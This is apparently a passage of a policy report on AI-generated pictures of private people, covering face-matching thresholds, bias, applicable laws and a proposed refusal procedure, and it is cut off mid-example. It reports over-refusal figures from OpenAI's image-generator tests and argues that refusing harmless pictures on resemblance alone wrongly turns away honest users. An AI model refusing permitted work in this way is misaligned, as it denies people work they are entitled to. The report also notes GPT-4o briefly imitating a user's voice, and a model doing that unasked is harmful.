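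The same control works for a register. The company collects photographs of several thousand consenting people who haven't enrolled, runs each photograph through the whole register, and raises the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. This measures the false-alarm rate directly, without the formula or the vendor's figures. The test should also include invented faces from the company's own generator, since the matcher will mostly be checking those.

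### Twins and lookalikes

According to Grother, 0.7% of people in the United States, or about one in 140, have an identical twin, and 2.4% have a fraternal twin. Matchers give identical twins very high scores, and no useful threshold reliably separates them. If the clerk enrols and has an identical twin, the company will block her sister's face too. Ordinary siblings pose a milder version of the same problem. Apple says Face ID wrongly accepts a stranger about once in a million attempts, but that the risk is higher for siblings who look alike and for children under 13.

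For someone with no close relatives, the number of lookalikes depends on how many people the company searches. No threshold on the picture alone would have protected the gun shop owner whom strangers mistook for the masked officer, because the face in the picture was invented and the matcher would have had no particular person to look for.

### Uneven error rates between groups

A single threshold produces very different error rates for different groups of people. In 2019 NIST found that false match rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while the rates of missed matches often varied by a factor of less than 3. In Grother's summary, false match rates are higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the oldest and youngest. The size of the gaps depends heavily on the algorithm, and some algorithms developed in China have low false match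 rates on Chinese faces.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, gaps between demographic groups appear even in pristine portraits, because an algorithm can give higher similarity scores to all pairs within one group. One possible cause is that its training data included too few people from that group.

Grother gives false match rates for one 2023 algorithm with a threshold meant to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. When it compared different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If a register contains 100 people from each of these groups, a generated face that looks like a young Polish man has a 0.6% chance of falsely matching at least one person in the corresponding group, compared with 75% for a face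 that looks like an older Nigerian woman.

Users who want pictures of older Nigerian women would therefore often be refused, and a company that looked only at its average rate wouldn't notice. It could raise the threshold for everyone to suit the worst-served group, but it would then miss more true matches in every group. It would do better to give each enrolled person her own threshold. The company compares her photograph with those of many consenting strangers, including plenty who resemble her in age, sex and origin, and raises her threshold until few of them match. This requires a varied collection of strangers' photographs, but the company doesn't have to guess the race of anyone in a user's picture.

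Picture quality also causes uneven errors. Grother shows that very small faces can produce high scores between strangers, and that turning the head to the side raises both kinds of error. In the 2025 comparison by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, one real photograph of a person in a face mask was among the closest matches for seven synthetic sets, probably because the matcher had learned to treat covered or distorted faces as alike. A company should exclude faces that are too small, covered or distorted from the automatic check and handle them another way.

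### Whether people judge better than machines

Many companies would have staff look at flagged pictures before refusing them. Grother's summary of the research suggests that this helps less than hoped, because algorithms are far better than people at comparing photographs of strangers, especially when the people are tired, untrained or in a hurry. He also gives the examples of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom American police wrongly arrested after face searches, although a person is supposed to review the software's suggestions in such investigations.

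If 99 of every 100 flagged pictures are false alarms, moderators will get used to clicking "no match" and may do so for the one true match.

People do better than machines with faces they know well, and sometimes with twins and siblings if the pictures are good enough. They can also rule out a match from a small detail, such as a mole that appears in only one of the pictures. The clerk's colleagues know her face well, so if a company sets and checks its threshold using photographs of people its reviewers don't know, the threshold will let through some pictures in which her colleagues recognise her at once.

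When the clerk complains about a particular picture, the company should therefore give more weight to her judgment, and that of people who know her, than to the face-matching score. A false complaint does the company little harm because it concerns only one existing picture.

### Checking against approved voices instead

OpenAI had a similar problem with voices when it released GPT-4o in 2024. The model could imitate a voice from a short recording, and during testing it occasionally slipped into imitating the user's own voice. According to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI allowed only a few preset voices that it had created with voice actors. This avoided the need for a list of banned voices, which would have required a recording of everyone who might object. A classifier compared the speech with the chosen preset while the model was talking, and cut it off if the voice didn't match.

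Allowing only approved voices avoids the enrolment problem, because OpenAI needs recordings only of the actors. Everyone else's voice is off limits, including the clerk's, which OpenAI has never heard. The classifier also makes far fewer comparisons, just one or a handful if it checks all the presets, however many people it protects. If it fails to recognise an approved voice, the user has to repeat a question, whereas failing to recognise a voice on a banned list would release an imitation of a real person.

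An assistant needs only a few voices, but most people use an image generator to create faces that don't exist yet, and nobody can approve those in advance. Advance approval can still work for narrower products. An advertising tool could restrict its output to models who had signed a contract. A portrait service could require each output to match a live scan of the account holder, and Sora's cameo feature applied the same principle to people who had agreed to appear. A general generator could apply it only to edits of real photographs, requiring the face in the output to match someone who has given permission.

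The check is then a single comparison, so the company can set the false match rate at one in a million and still recognise nearly all honest users from a good scan. The check is weakest against close relatives. If the clerk's identical twin had an account, she could use her own face to make the vodka picture.

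## Working out what the law requires

A face-matching score shows how likely it is that two pictures show the same person, but whether that person has a legal claim, and against whom, depends on the country. A company needs to know whether each body of law protects people who aren't famous, when it treats a picture as depicting a particular person, whether it prohibits making, sharing or selling the picture, and whether it holds the user, the host or the developer liable. The vodka picture is a hard test because it is neither sexual nor commercial, while most of the newest laws cover only sexual pictures and the oldest American one mainly covers commercial use.

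### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the clerk just as it protects a film star. It applies to *personal data*, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. To judge whether someone is identifiable, a company must consider any means of identification that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The clerk can therefore count as identifiable even if the company doesn't know who she is, because the user who receives the picture does.

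The information also has to relate to her. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. An edited newsletter photograph clearly meets this test, and so does a training photograph that a model reproduces. An invented face that happens to look like the clerk probably doesn't. But if the man puts her name under an invented face, the picture's purpose and effect both concern her, so it probably becomes personal data about her. The GDPR can therefore help her even where a test based on resemblance would not.

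In January 2026 Spain's data protection authority applied these rules to photographs of other people. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the authority treats uploading, altering or generating a picture of somebody as processing that person's data, even if the result looks harmless and the user never shares it. The authority lists risks that arise once a picture circulates, such as falsely attributing behaviour to someone. Even if the picture never circulates, the provider may keep copies or use the photograph for undisclosed purposes, and the person shown will struggle to exercise her rights over it. On this reading, the clerk has rights from the moment the man uploads her photograph.

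The GDPR may not apply to the man himself, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption probably covers a picture he keeps on his phone but probably not one he posts to forty colleagues to humiliate her, though the boundary is uncertain for small groups. It doesn't extend to the company that provides the tool.

The company needs a lawful basis for processing the clerk's face. It can't rely on her consent, because it has never been in contact with her. It will usually claim *legitimate interests*, which means weighing its own and its users' reasons against her rights and what she could reasonably expect. She could expect colleagues to see her photograph in the newsletter, but not a generator to pose her beside a bottle. The same test will usually favour a user who wants to restore his parents' wedding photograph.

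Hosts can be responsible too. In December 2025 the Court of Justice decided *Russmedia*, which concerned a fake advertisement on a Romanian website that presented a private woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The court held that the website's operator shared responsibility for the data in the advertisement. If an advertisement contains sensitive data, the operator has to check before publication that the advertiser is the person shown or has her explicit consent. The ruling depended on the sexual content, so it doesn't obviously apply to the vodka picture. A site that hosts AI models for generating pornography of named women looks much closer to the Romanian operator's position.

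In February 2026, a few weeks after Grok flooded X with sexualised pictures, about 60 data protection authorities from around the world published a joint statement on AI-generated imagery. They called on developers to prevent non-consensual pictures of real people, explain what their systems can do, offer an accessible way to request removal, and give children extra protection. The statement creates no new duties, but the signatories can enforce existing laws.

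### When the model itself is personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, addressed trained models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at Ireland's request. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk both that somebody could extract personal data about the people whose data trained it and that a query could bring out such data, whether or not the user intended it. The Board did not accept, as a general rule, some developers' argument that a model contains no personal data because it contains only weights.

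The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant" and left national authorities to decide case by case. Extraction tests recover only a tiny share of the training pictures, but each recovered portrait shows a real person. The Board expects developers to document how well their models resist known attacks, including membership inference and the extraction of training data. A developer that has never run these tests will therefore find it hard to show that its model is anonymous.

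Some removal methods help more than others here. Damping a memorised photograph during generation makes it harder to retrieve with a query but no harder to extract from the weights, so it may satisfy the Board only if the company keeps the model on its own servers.

The opinion is much clearer about fine-tuned models. The Board concludes, for example, that a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate her voice cannot be anonymous. The same reasoning applies to a file fine-tuned to draw the clerk's face, so anyone who shares the file is sharing personal data about her, even if they share no picture.

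Developers can base training on legitimate interests if they pass the same weighing test, and the Board counts measures such as excluding certain sources or honouring objections in their favour. An authority can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to retrain the model or, in serious cases, delete it. A company that deploys somebody else's model should assess for itself how the developer trained it. But if the developer made the model truly anonymous before deployment, the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful.

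### Limits on face matching

Data protection law also restricts the safeguards. A photograph alone is not biometric data under the GDPR, but a face embedding that a company computes to identify someone is. Processing it is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Only people who enrol in a register can give that consent, so scanning anyone else's face requires a different exception. Comparing an output with the photograph in the same request is easier to defend, because the company never tries to find out who the person is.

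Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, whether or not they are famous. A company that ran every output through a face-matching system could face claims from people who had never used its service.

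### Image rights in Germany and China

Since 1907, a German statute usually called the KUG has prohibited distributing or publicly displaying anyone's portrait without their consent. Famous people get less protection than private individuals because the statute has an exception for pictures of contemporary history. Other exceptions cover public gatherings, some works of art, and pictures in which people appear only incidentally in a landscape. No exception applies if publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown.

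German courts treat a person as recognisable if people who know her could recognise her, even if strangers couldn't and her face isn't visible. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice found a goalkeeper recognisable in a photograph taken from behind. A portrait can also be a drawing, so a generated picture can qualify, and a caption can make the person recognisable when the picture alone doesn't. A company that asks only strangers whether a picture looks like someone therefore applies a weaker test than a German court would.

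The KUG covers distribution and display. Distribution doesn't have to reach the public, so posting in a work chat can be enough. If the man only makes the picture and keeps it, the clerk has to rely on the general right of personality, which German courts derive from the constitution, and the outcome depends on how a court weighs their interests. Breaking the KUG is also a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but prosecutors act only if the person shown files a complaint.

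Chinese law goes further because it covers making a picture. Article 1018 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, defines a likeness as an external image by which others can identify a specific person, in any medium. Article 1019 bans making, using or publishing someone's likeness without consent, apart from legal exceptions such as news reporting, and specifically bans forging one with information technology. An earlier statute banned only use for profit, which would have left the clerk without a claim, but the Code dropped that condition.

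The Code extends the same protection to voices. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings had been used in a text-to-speech product without her permission. The court considered whether listeners could connect the synthetic voice with her from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. She earned her living with her voice, so the case is indirect evidence of how the law applies to private people, who would have to rely on friends and relatives to recognise their voices.

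China also places a duty on developers. Since January 2023, companies that let users edit faces or voices have had to prompt them to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The man in the clerk's department could click through such a prompt, but he could no longer claim he didn't know he needed consent.

### Denmark's bill

In October 2026 the Danish culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a bill that would give people automatic intellectual property rights over their appearance and voice, according to World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill*. They would not have to be famous or register anything. The bill covers lifelike digital imitations shared without the person's consent. It is also meant to make technology companies remove illegal deepfakes quickly, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele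 AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that satire, parody, and political or social criticism would remain legal under the bill unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. The vodka picture is unlikely to count as criticism, though the man might well call it satire.

The bill follows a June 2025 political agreement. It still needed parliament's approval when Stampe presented it, as The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reports. She hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year.

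Rønde (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, recommends it as a starting point for Europe, on the principle that people should keep control over their identities even when convincing impersonations are cheap to make. Treating a face as intellectual property might also finally get the clerk an answer if platforms handle the new right like copyright, since copyright complaints were the ones that worked in the earlier audit of X.

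### The right of publicity and state laws

The right of publicity, which covers the commercial use of a person's name or face, now mostly helps celebrities, but in New York the law began with a private person. In 1902 the state's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had put on 25,000 posters without asking her. The next year the legislature passed a statute that lets any living person sue if someone uses their name or picture for advertising or trade without consent.

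The clerk could rely on such a statute if an advertiser used her face, though her damages might be small. It does not help her against the man in her department, because he isn't selling anything.

*Is This Real?* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how states have started to fill this gap with laws against AI impersonation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives everyone a property right in their voice and likeness. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised likeness available to the public, for profit or not, and to anyone who supplies a tool whose main purpose is to produce one. That would cover somebody who publishes a fine-tuned model of the clerk, but a court might not regard sharing a likeness in a department chat as making it available to the public.

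Her best American claim over the vodka picture is probably defamation, because the picture falsely suggests that she was drunk at work. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), private people have usually needed to prove only negligence, while public figures must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. But she would have to find a lawyer and sue, and a suit against the platform would probably fail because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for what their users post.

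### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right for everyone. Members of Congress introduced it in the Senate and the House on 20 May 2026 (Cole and Borchard, *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 18 June (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate, but Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Designers should still know its terms, since they are the most detailed attempt so far to divide responsibility between users, hosts and developers.

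The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines a *digital replica* as a new, highly realistic computer-generated depiction that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. An edited photograph counts if the edit materially changes the fundamental character of the person's appearance. The bill does not specify who must find the person readily identifiable. A court that required strangers to recognize the person would reject most private people's claims, while one that followed the German approach would accept the clerk's.

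Making a replica would remain legal. The bill targets two other acts:

- **Making a replica available to the public without permission.** The man would be liable if a court regarded a chat with forty members as public. He would also have to know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that the clerk had not agreed.
- **Offering a product made for replicas of particular people.** This covers a product that somebody designs mainly to depict a "specifically identified" person without permission, markets for that purpose, or could sell for little else. A shared file fine-tuned on the clerk's face fits this description. An app that undresses anyone in an uploaded photograph might not, because its maker has no particular person in mind.

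The bill shields the developer of a general image generator from liability for replicas that users publish, unless the generator falls into the second category. The bill would therefore put little pressure on developers to add checks on uploaded photographs, the safeguard that best protects private people.

The committee also added an exception for anyone who publishes a replica whose resemblance to a real person is purely coincidental, if that person has no public recognition or her likeness has no commercial value. A disclaimer about resemblance would not count as evidence of coincidence. The gun shop owner whom strangers mistook for a masked officer would therefore probably have no claim over the picture itself. A company would benefit from keeping records that show no photograph or name of the person went into the request.

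The clerk could claim fixed damages of $5,000 from an individual for each fake, or her actual losses if they were higher, so she wouldn't have to show that her face had a market price. She could also subpoena a platform to identify an anonymous poster, and if she won, the court would award her reasonable legal fees. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 for each fake.

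Under the bill, a person can license her likeness for at most ten years, and nobody else can acquire the right itself while she is alive. The licence must be a signed document that describes the intended uses, so a general clause in an app's terms of service would probably not be enough. A licence for someone under 18 could last no more than five years and would need a court's approval.

### Intimate pictures

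Legislators have acted faster on sexual fakes. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. The person need not be famous, and a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark can be enough to identify them. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it.

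Platforms that host user content must remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission had begun enforcing this duty by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The Act does not ban making and keeping such a picture, and it does not cover the vodka picture at all.

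England and Wales have no general right to one's own image, but since January 2024 it has been an offence there to share an intimate picture of someone without their consent, even if it only appears to show them. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create such a picture of an adult, or to ask somebody else to, without the adult's consent. This applies whether or not the victim is famous, and even if the picture is never shared. In December 2025 the UK government also announced a ban on tools designed to undress people in pictures.

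In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add a ban to the AI Act on systems that make intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. The agreed ban covers undressing apps and general generators released without reasonable safeguards, and companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, it makes the legality of a general generator depend on the quality of its filters.

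### Labels

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated pictures, audio and video in a form that software can detect. It also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. According to Baker McKenzie, the first draft of a voluntary code for this duty proposes a common icon and, until one exists, a two-letter label such as "AI" or "KI". Both duties were due to apply from August 2026, and the May agreement gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

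The man in the clerk's department isn't acting in a professional capacity, so he has no duty to disclose anything. The machine-readable mark may help the clerk more, because it could let her prove to her manager that the picture is fake. But it doesn't address consent, and a picture labelled "AI" can still humiliate her. Under the NO FAKES Act, a label would be no defence.

### Free expression, parody and news

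Critics of likeness rights fear that platforms will remove lawful pictures to be safe. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the NO FAKES Act would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the privacy harms of AI replicas. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a dangerous financial incentive to remove too much and burdens creators with an unworkable procedure for restoring their work.

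Under the bill, a creator whose parody is removed must sign a notarized counter-notice under penalty of perjury and accept a court's jurisdiction. The platform may then restore the parody, but only after at least 14 days, when a joke about the news is no longer timely. The bill does not make platforms liable to creators for wrongly removing parodies.

The bill's supporters point to its exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, none of which protects sexually explicit replicas. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, an account of an earlier version from Senator Blackburn's office, also presented the counter-notice as a protection for free speech. Anyone who knowingly sends a false complaint would owe at least $25,000. A platform that reasonably believed a picture was not a replica would owe only actual damages if a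 court disagreed. This rule does more than the exceptions to reduce the incentive to remove too much. But it covers doubts about whether a picture is a replica, so it may not help a platform that recognises a replica and takes it for parody.

The bill expressly rules out a general duty to monitor, although Tech Times reported that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likenesses. Social networks and similar sites would have to use digital fingerprints to block new uploads of a picture that somebody had already reported, which is far less intrusive than scanning every face.

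These objections are strongest for politicians and celebrities, because the public has good reason to mock and discuss them. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a famous preacher, relying on the value of debate about public figures. Few jokes about a payroll clerk contribute to public debate. A newspaper may want to report on the vodka picture as an example of workplace abuse, but it can blur her face. Strong protection for private people therefore restricts free expression much less than the same protection for senators would, provided that someone can tell the two groups apart. The exceptions still matter when a private person becomes part of the news, and for artists and biographers who depict ordinary lives.

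Among the laws in force, the GDPR and the German and Chinese image rights give the clerk the clearest claims over the vodka picture. The table compares the main laws.

| Law | Protects people with no fame? | When a depiction counts | Unlawful act | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Yes | It relates to someone whom anybody could reasonably identify | Processing without a lawful basis, including making | Developer, often the host, and users outside private life |
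| KUG (Germany) | Yes, more than famous people | Acquaintances could recognise her | Distributing or displaying | Whoever distributes or displays it |
| Civil Code (China) | Yes | Others can identify her, in any medium | Making, using or publishing | Whoever does so, including companies |
| Danish bill (before parliament in October 2026) | Yes | Lifelike imitation of appearance or voice | Sharing | User, with removal duties for platforms |
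| Right of publicity (US states) | In principle, but her damages may be small | Identifiable name, face or voice | Commercial use | Whoever profits from the use |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Yes | Recognisable voice or likeness | Making it available to the public, or supplying a dedicated tool | User and toolmaker |
| NO FAKES Act (blocked in the Senate in September 2026) | Yes, except for chance resemblance | Highly realistic and readily identifiable | Making it available to the public, or supplying a dedicated tool | User, host after notice, and maker of a dedicated tool |
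| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Yes | Realistic intimate picture with an identifying feature | Publishing | User, and platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline |
| Intimate image offences (England and Wales) | Yes | Appears to show her in an intimate state | Creating, requesting or sharing | User |
| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Yes, but only through disclosure | Resembles a real person and could pass as authentic | Failing to mark or disclose | Developer and professional users |

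## Deciding when a resemblance should lead to refusal

Most of the clerk's legal claims over the vodka picture arise only when the man posts it. The company has to decide whether to refuse the request before then, within seconds and without knowing who she is. The procedure below is a proposal for making that decision, based on the test results and laws above. No company has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

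For each request, the company considers what links the picture to a real person, how the picture would affect her, whether she or someone entitled to speak for her has agreed, and how easily people would recognise her and believe the scene. It can then comply, alter the picture, generate a different face, ask the user for something, or refuse.

### What links the picture to a real person

An output is most strongly linked to a real person when the user supplied a photograph or the model was fine-tuned on one person, because the face then came from somebody in particular. The exception is when the user supplied a picture of an invented person.

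A full name with an employer, town or job comes next. The model will probably invent the face, but the user evidently means a real person, and anyone who sees the name under the picture will think of that person.

A close match with a training photograph is weaker evidence for refusal. The user may have typed only "woman in a floral T-shirt", and the matching software may be wrong. The company also finds a match only if it checks for one, using a threshold set on people absent from the model's training data.

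Mere resemblance is the weakest link. The generated face looks like hers, but nothing in the request or the training data points to her.

### What the picture would do to her

A good first test is whether the person depicted would have to deny the picture if it reached people who know her. She wouldn't have to deny a sunnier background, but she would have to deny an added vodka bottle, an arrest or a kiss with a colleague, because each misrepresents her conduct.

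Some pictures are meant to deceive a particular person, such as a landlord who wants proof that the woman shown visited the flat, and her denial may come too late. Others make her seem to endorse a product in an advertisement she may never see.

Sexual content harms the person it depicts even if no one believes it is real. If it involves a child, the company running the model should refuse to generate it regardless of resemblance, even if the child is invented.

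The company should also refuse to guess at a real person's hidden face, because the guess can harm someone who has nothing to do with the request, as the unmasking of the ICE officer did.

The table gives the default response for adults when the company has no evidence of consent.

| Link to a real person | Harmless scene | False conduct, deception or endorsement | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
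| Supplied photo or fine-tuned model | Comply | Ask for her consent; without it, alter or refuse | Refuse |
| Name with details | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |
| Match with a training photo | Different face | Different face | Different face, if the company allows such content at all |
| Mere resemblance | Comply | Comply, but change the face after a credible complaint | As for any invented adult, but change the face after a credible complaint |

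Changing the face solves the problem only when the user didn't ask for anyone specific. If the request names a particular clerk, a picture of any woman will still represent her, because the caption identifies her.

### Who can consent, and to what

Only the person shown can consent to a picture that would otherwise harm her. The more a false claim of consent would harm her, the more evidence the company running the model should require. It can take the user's word for a retouched wedding photograph, but it should get consent directly from a woman before generating a picture of her drunk at her desk.

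A person's agreement to one picture of them doesn't cover every other picture. Francheska Pujols, a New York fashion model, sued the clothing company Rainbow USA in 2026 over pictures derived from a licensed photo shoot. According to *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?*, by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, her licence let Rainbow make certain changes to specified photographs and videos. She alleges that Rainbow used AI to show her in poses, clothes and settings she never modelled, and that at least one picture exposed her undergarments. The OECD's *Model Sues Fashion Brand Over Unauthorized AI-Generated Images* (2026) differs slightly in placing the pictures after her contract expired. The case is at an early stage, and these are allegations.

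Old contracts cause part of the problem because they often allow a brand to "edit" or "alter" a photograph, by which their drafters meant cropping and colour correction. Newer contracts can be just as loose. Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* warns that in China a company can reuse a face licensed for one AI advertisement indefinitely. The Spinoff's *Huffer, the AI accusation and the question that remains* (2026) reports that H&M chose a narrower arrangement in 2025, when it introduced digital twins of real models who kept ownership of their twins.

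A general image service has no contract with the clerk, but it can ask for her consent to the finished picture. The man would send her a link, she would pass a live identity check so that he couldn't approve the picture himself, and the company would release it only if she agreed. This might take a day instead of ten seconds, but few requests would need it. A man who wants to humiliate her usually won't send the link.

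Parents can agree to harmless pictures of their children, but a company can't easily confirm that a user is the parent. OpenAI avoided this problem in March 2025 by refusing all edits to photographs of children. A less strict rule would allow changes to lighting or background that leave the child's face, body and clothes unchanged. Nobody can consent on behalf of the dead, but close relatives usually have the best claim to decide, and the company can let them unless the picture would be deceptive or degrading.

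### How realistic and how recognisable

Realism matters most when an image could deceive people or falsely show someone's conduct. Nobody would believe a picture of the clerk riding a dragon. But a drawing style should not excuse sexual or humiliating content. *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-related Cases* (Davidson and Ng, 2026) describes a dispute in which one member of a chat group used AI to turn another member's profile photograph into an anime-style picture of that person in revealing clothing, then posted it in the group. Everyone there could recognise whose profile photograph it came from, even though it was clearly a drawing.

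To judge whether people will recognise the person in a picture, the company should imagine the people the user is likely to show it to. Cropping out the face may not prevent recognition. In August 2026 the Chinese blogger Zhou Baizi, who has 310,000 followers and runs a clothes shop, found that an underwear seller had used AI to replace the skirts in her photographs with its own products. Her followers had mistaken the seller's shop for a new one of hers. After she sent a lawyer's letter, the seller removed some pictures and cut the head off others, but the pose and the top were still hers, according to the Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报's *博主吐槽被商家AI“融脸”成内裤广告模特，涉事店铺已下架相关图片及商品* (2026).

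### Why resemblance alone is not enough

Refusing to generate a harmless picture because it merely resembles someone protects almost nobody. A face matcher will find a real person who resembles nearly every generated face, so a model that refused in all these cases could generate almost no pictures of faces. If a generated picture of a woman watering tomatoes happens to look like a real woman, it shows nothing she would need to deny, and nobody used her photograph to make it.

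Refusal could harm the people it is meant to protect. If a service refuses whenever a face matches its register of enrolled people, a user can describe an acquaintance in detail and learn something from the response about whether that person has enrolled. Changing the face without telling the user would reveal much less.

Changing the face is also cheap. Someone who asked for a woman watering tomatoes doesn't usually care which woman, so the service can start again from different noise and deliver the next picture. If a share $a$ of faces fails the check each time, the service generates on average

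$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

pictures for every one it delivers. At $a=1\%$ it makes about 1% more pictures, and at 20% it makes 25% more. Refusing instead would turn away between one in 100 and one in five users who had done nothing wrong.

If the model has memorised a photograph, regenerating the image from different noise may bring the same face back, and the company will have to reword the prompt or reduce the memorised picture's influence. An illustrator who has drawn one character through five chapters won't accept a new face in the sixth, so the company should check for a resemblance when she first chooses the character.

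### What refusing costs

To measure the downside of refusing, OpenAI ran the same prompts through two sets of safeguards in its March 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generator. One set only filtered the request and the picture, while the other also let the chat model refuse before it called the generator. OpenAI measured how often the result was safe and how often the system avoided refusing something its policies allowed, called correct compliance here.

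| Prompts | Safe outcomes, without and with chat refusals | Correct compliance, without and with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, all policies | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Outside testers, violent, abusive or hateful pictures | 0.914 → 0.952 | 0.917 → 0.795 |
| Automatically written attacks, all policies | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Text prompts based on real use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

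For every 100 prompts from outside testers, chat refusals prevented 1.6 unsafe outcomes and added 8.5 wrongful refusals, or about five wrongful refusals for each unsafe outcome prevented. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures, the ratio was about three to one. OpenAI discusses bullying under that heading and admits that some abuse would be apparent only to its target, so the second ratio is probably the most relevant result for the vodka picture.

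Chat refusals barely changed either figure on prompts based on real use, which suggests that most users would hardly notice them. But those prompts were text only, so they are weak evidence about users who upload photographs of other people. None of the figures separates out pictures of real people.

Newer figures would be more useful because the filters have since changed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the later card for Images 2.5 report how many unsafe pictures get through, but neither gives a rate of wrongful refusals. Readers of those cards therefore couldn't tell if a company had lowered its unsafe rate by refusing more requests of every kind.

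Whether a ratio of five to one is acceptable depends on the harm. Suppose a share $q$ of requests of a certain kind would wrong the person shown. Each such picture does harm $H$, and each refusal costs an honest user $B$. Refusing all of these requests is better than granting all of them when

$$qH>(1-q)\,B.$$

A single level of strictness for all pictures of people will be too lax for some requests and too strict for others. If one in ten requests to put a photographed woman into a bikini is against her will, refusal is right when the harm is more than nine times an honest user's disappointment at being refused, which it surely is. If one in 10,000 requests to restore a wedding photograph is malicious, the harm would have to be about 10,000 times that disappointment, which is hard to imagine for a restored photograph. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody has published real figures for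 either request.

Altering a picture can largely avoid this drawback. The thinking mode of Images 2.0, which turns harmful requests into harmless pictures, produced pictures that broke the rules less than a third as often as the standard mode. But alteration works better for some kinds of request than others. In tests of the Images 2.5 model Sunburst, OpenAI recorded a safe picture for 74.5% of prompts in the category that includes compromising pictures of real people, but for only 10.4% of sexual prompts. Filters blocked the picture for nearly all the other sexual prompts.

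### Four simpler rules

The talent agency CAA wants every company to obtain "clear, documented consent" before using anyone's likeness, Axios reports. The best argument for this is that only the person herself knows what would hurt her. A filter would pass a portrait in which a user has removed a Muslim woman's headscarf, or a street scene that places a woman hiding from her ex-husband in the town where she now lives, because both images look ordinary. Requiring prior consent would prevent both, and it respects Kirkpatrick's point that a person's face is hers to authorise. But it would also stop someone from brightening a group photograph until all 14 people in it had agreed. The narrower proposal asks for consent only when the person would have to deny the picture or it could seriously harm her, so it will miss some harms that depend on facts only she knows. It can at least cover the headscarf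 if the rule applies to any request to uncover a person, not just to nudity.

An opt-out lets the few people who mind harmless pictures stop them, without a policy team guessing at their wishes, and the many who don't mind don't have to do anything. But as with Muse Image, it protects only people who hear about it in time, and the clerk probably wouldn't.

A ban on depicting real people is simple to apply. Software can detect a photorealistic person much more easily than it can judge whether that person consented or whether a joke is cruel, and moderators don't have to guess at anyone's motives. It may be the right rule for a service aimed at children or for a video tool in its first months. But it also prevents the restoration of old photographs of people, and it doesn't stop anyone from putting a real person's name under an invented face.

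In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour defended limits based only on content and described a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. Focusing on a picture's effects makes sense because most edits are harmless and consent is hard to verify. The proposal starts from this approach but departs from it for pictures that are harmful only if the person didn't agree. The vodka picture, for example, is a good joke if the clerk ordered it herself, but the model can't tell from the picture whether she did.

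### Seven requests

A man uploads a selfie and asks for a picture of himself as an astronaut. The company should comply without checking that the face is his, because the picture wouldn't embarrass anyone. If he asks to be shown slumped at a desk beside a vodka bottle, the company should ask for a live selfie, compare it with the upload and comply if they match.

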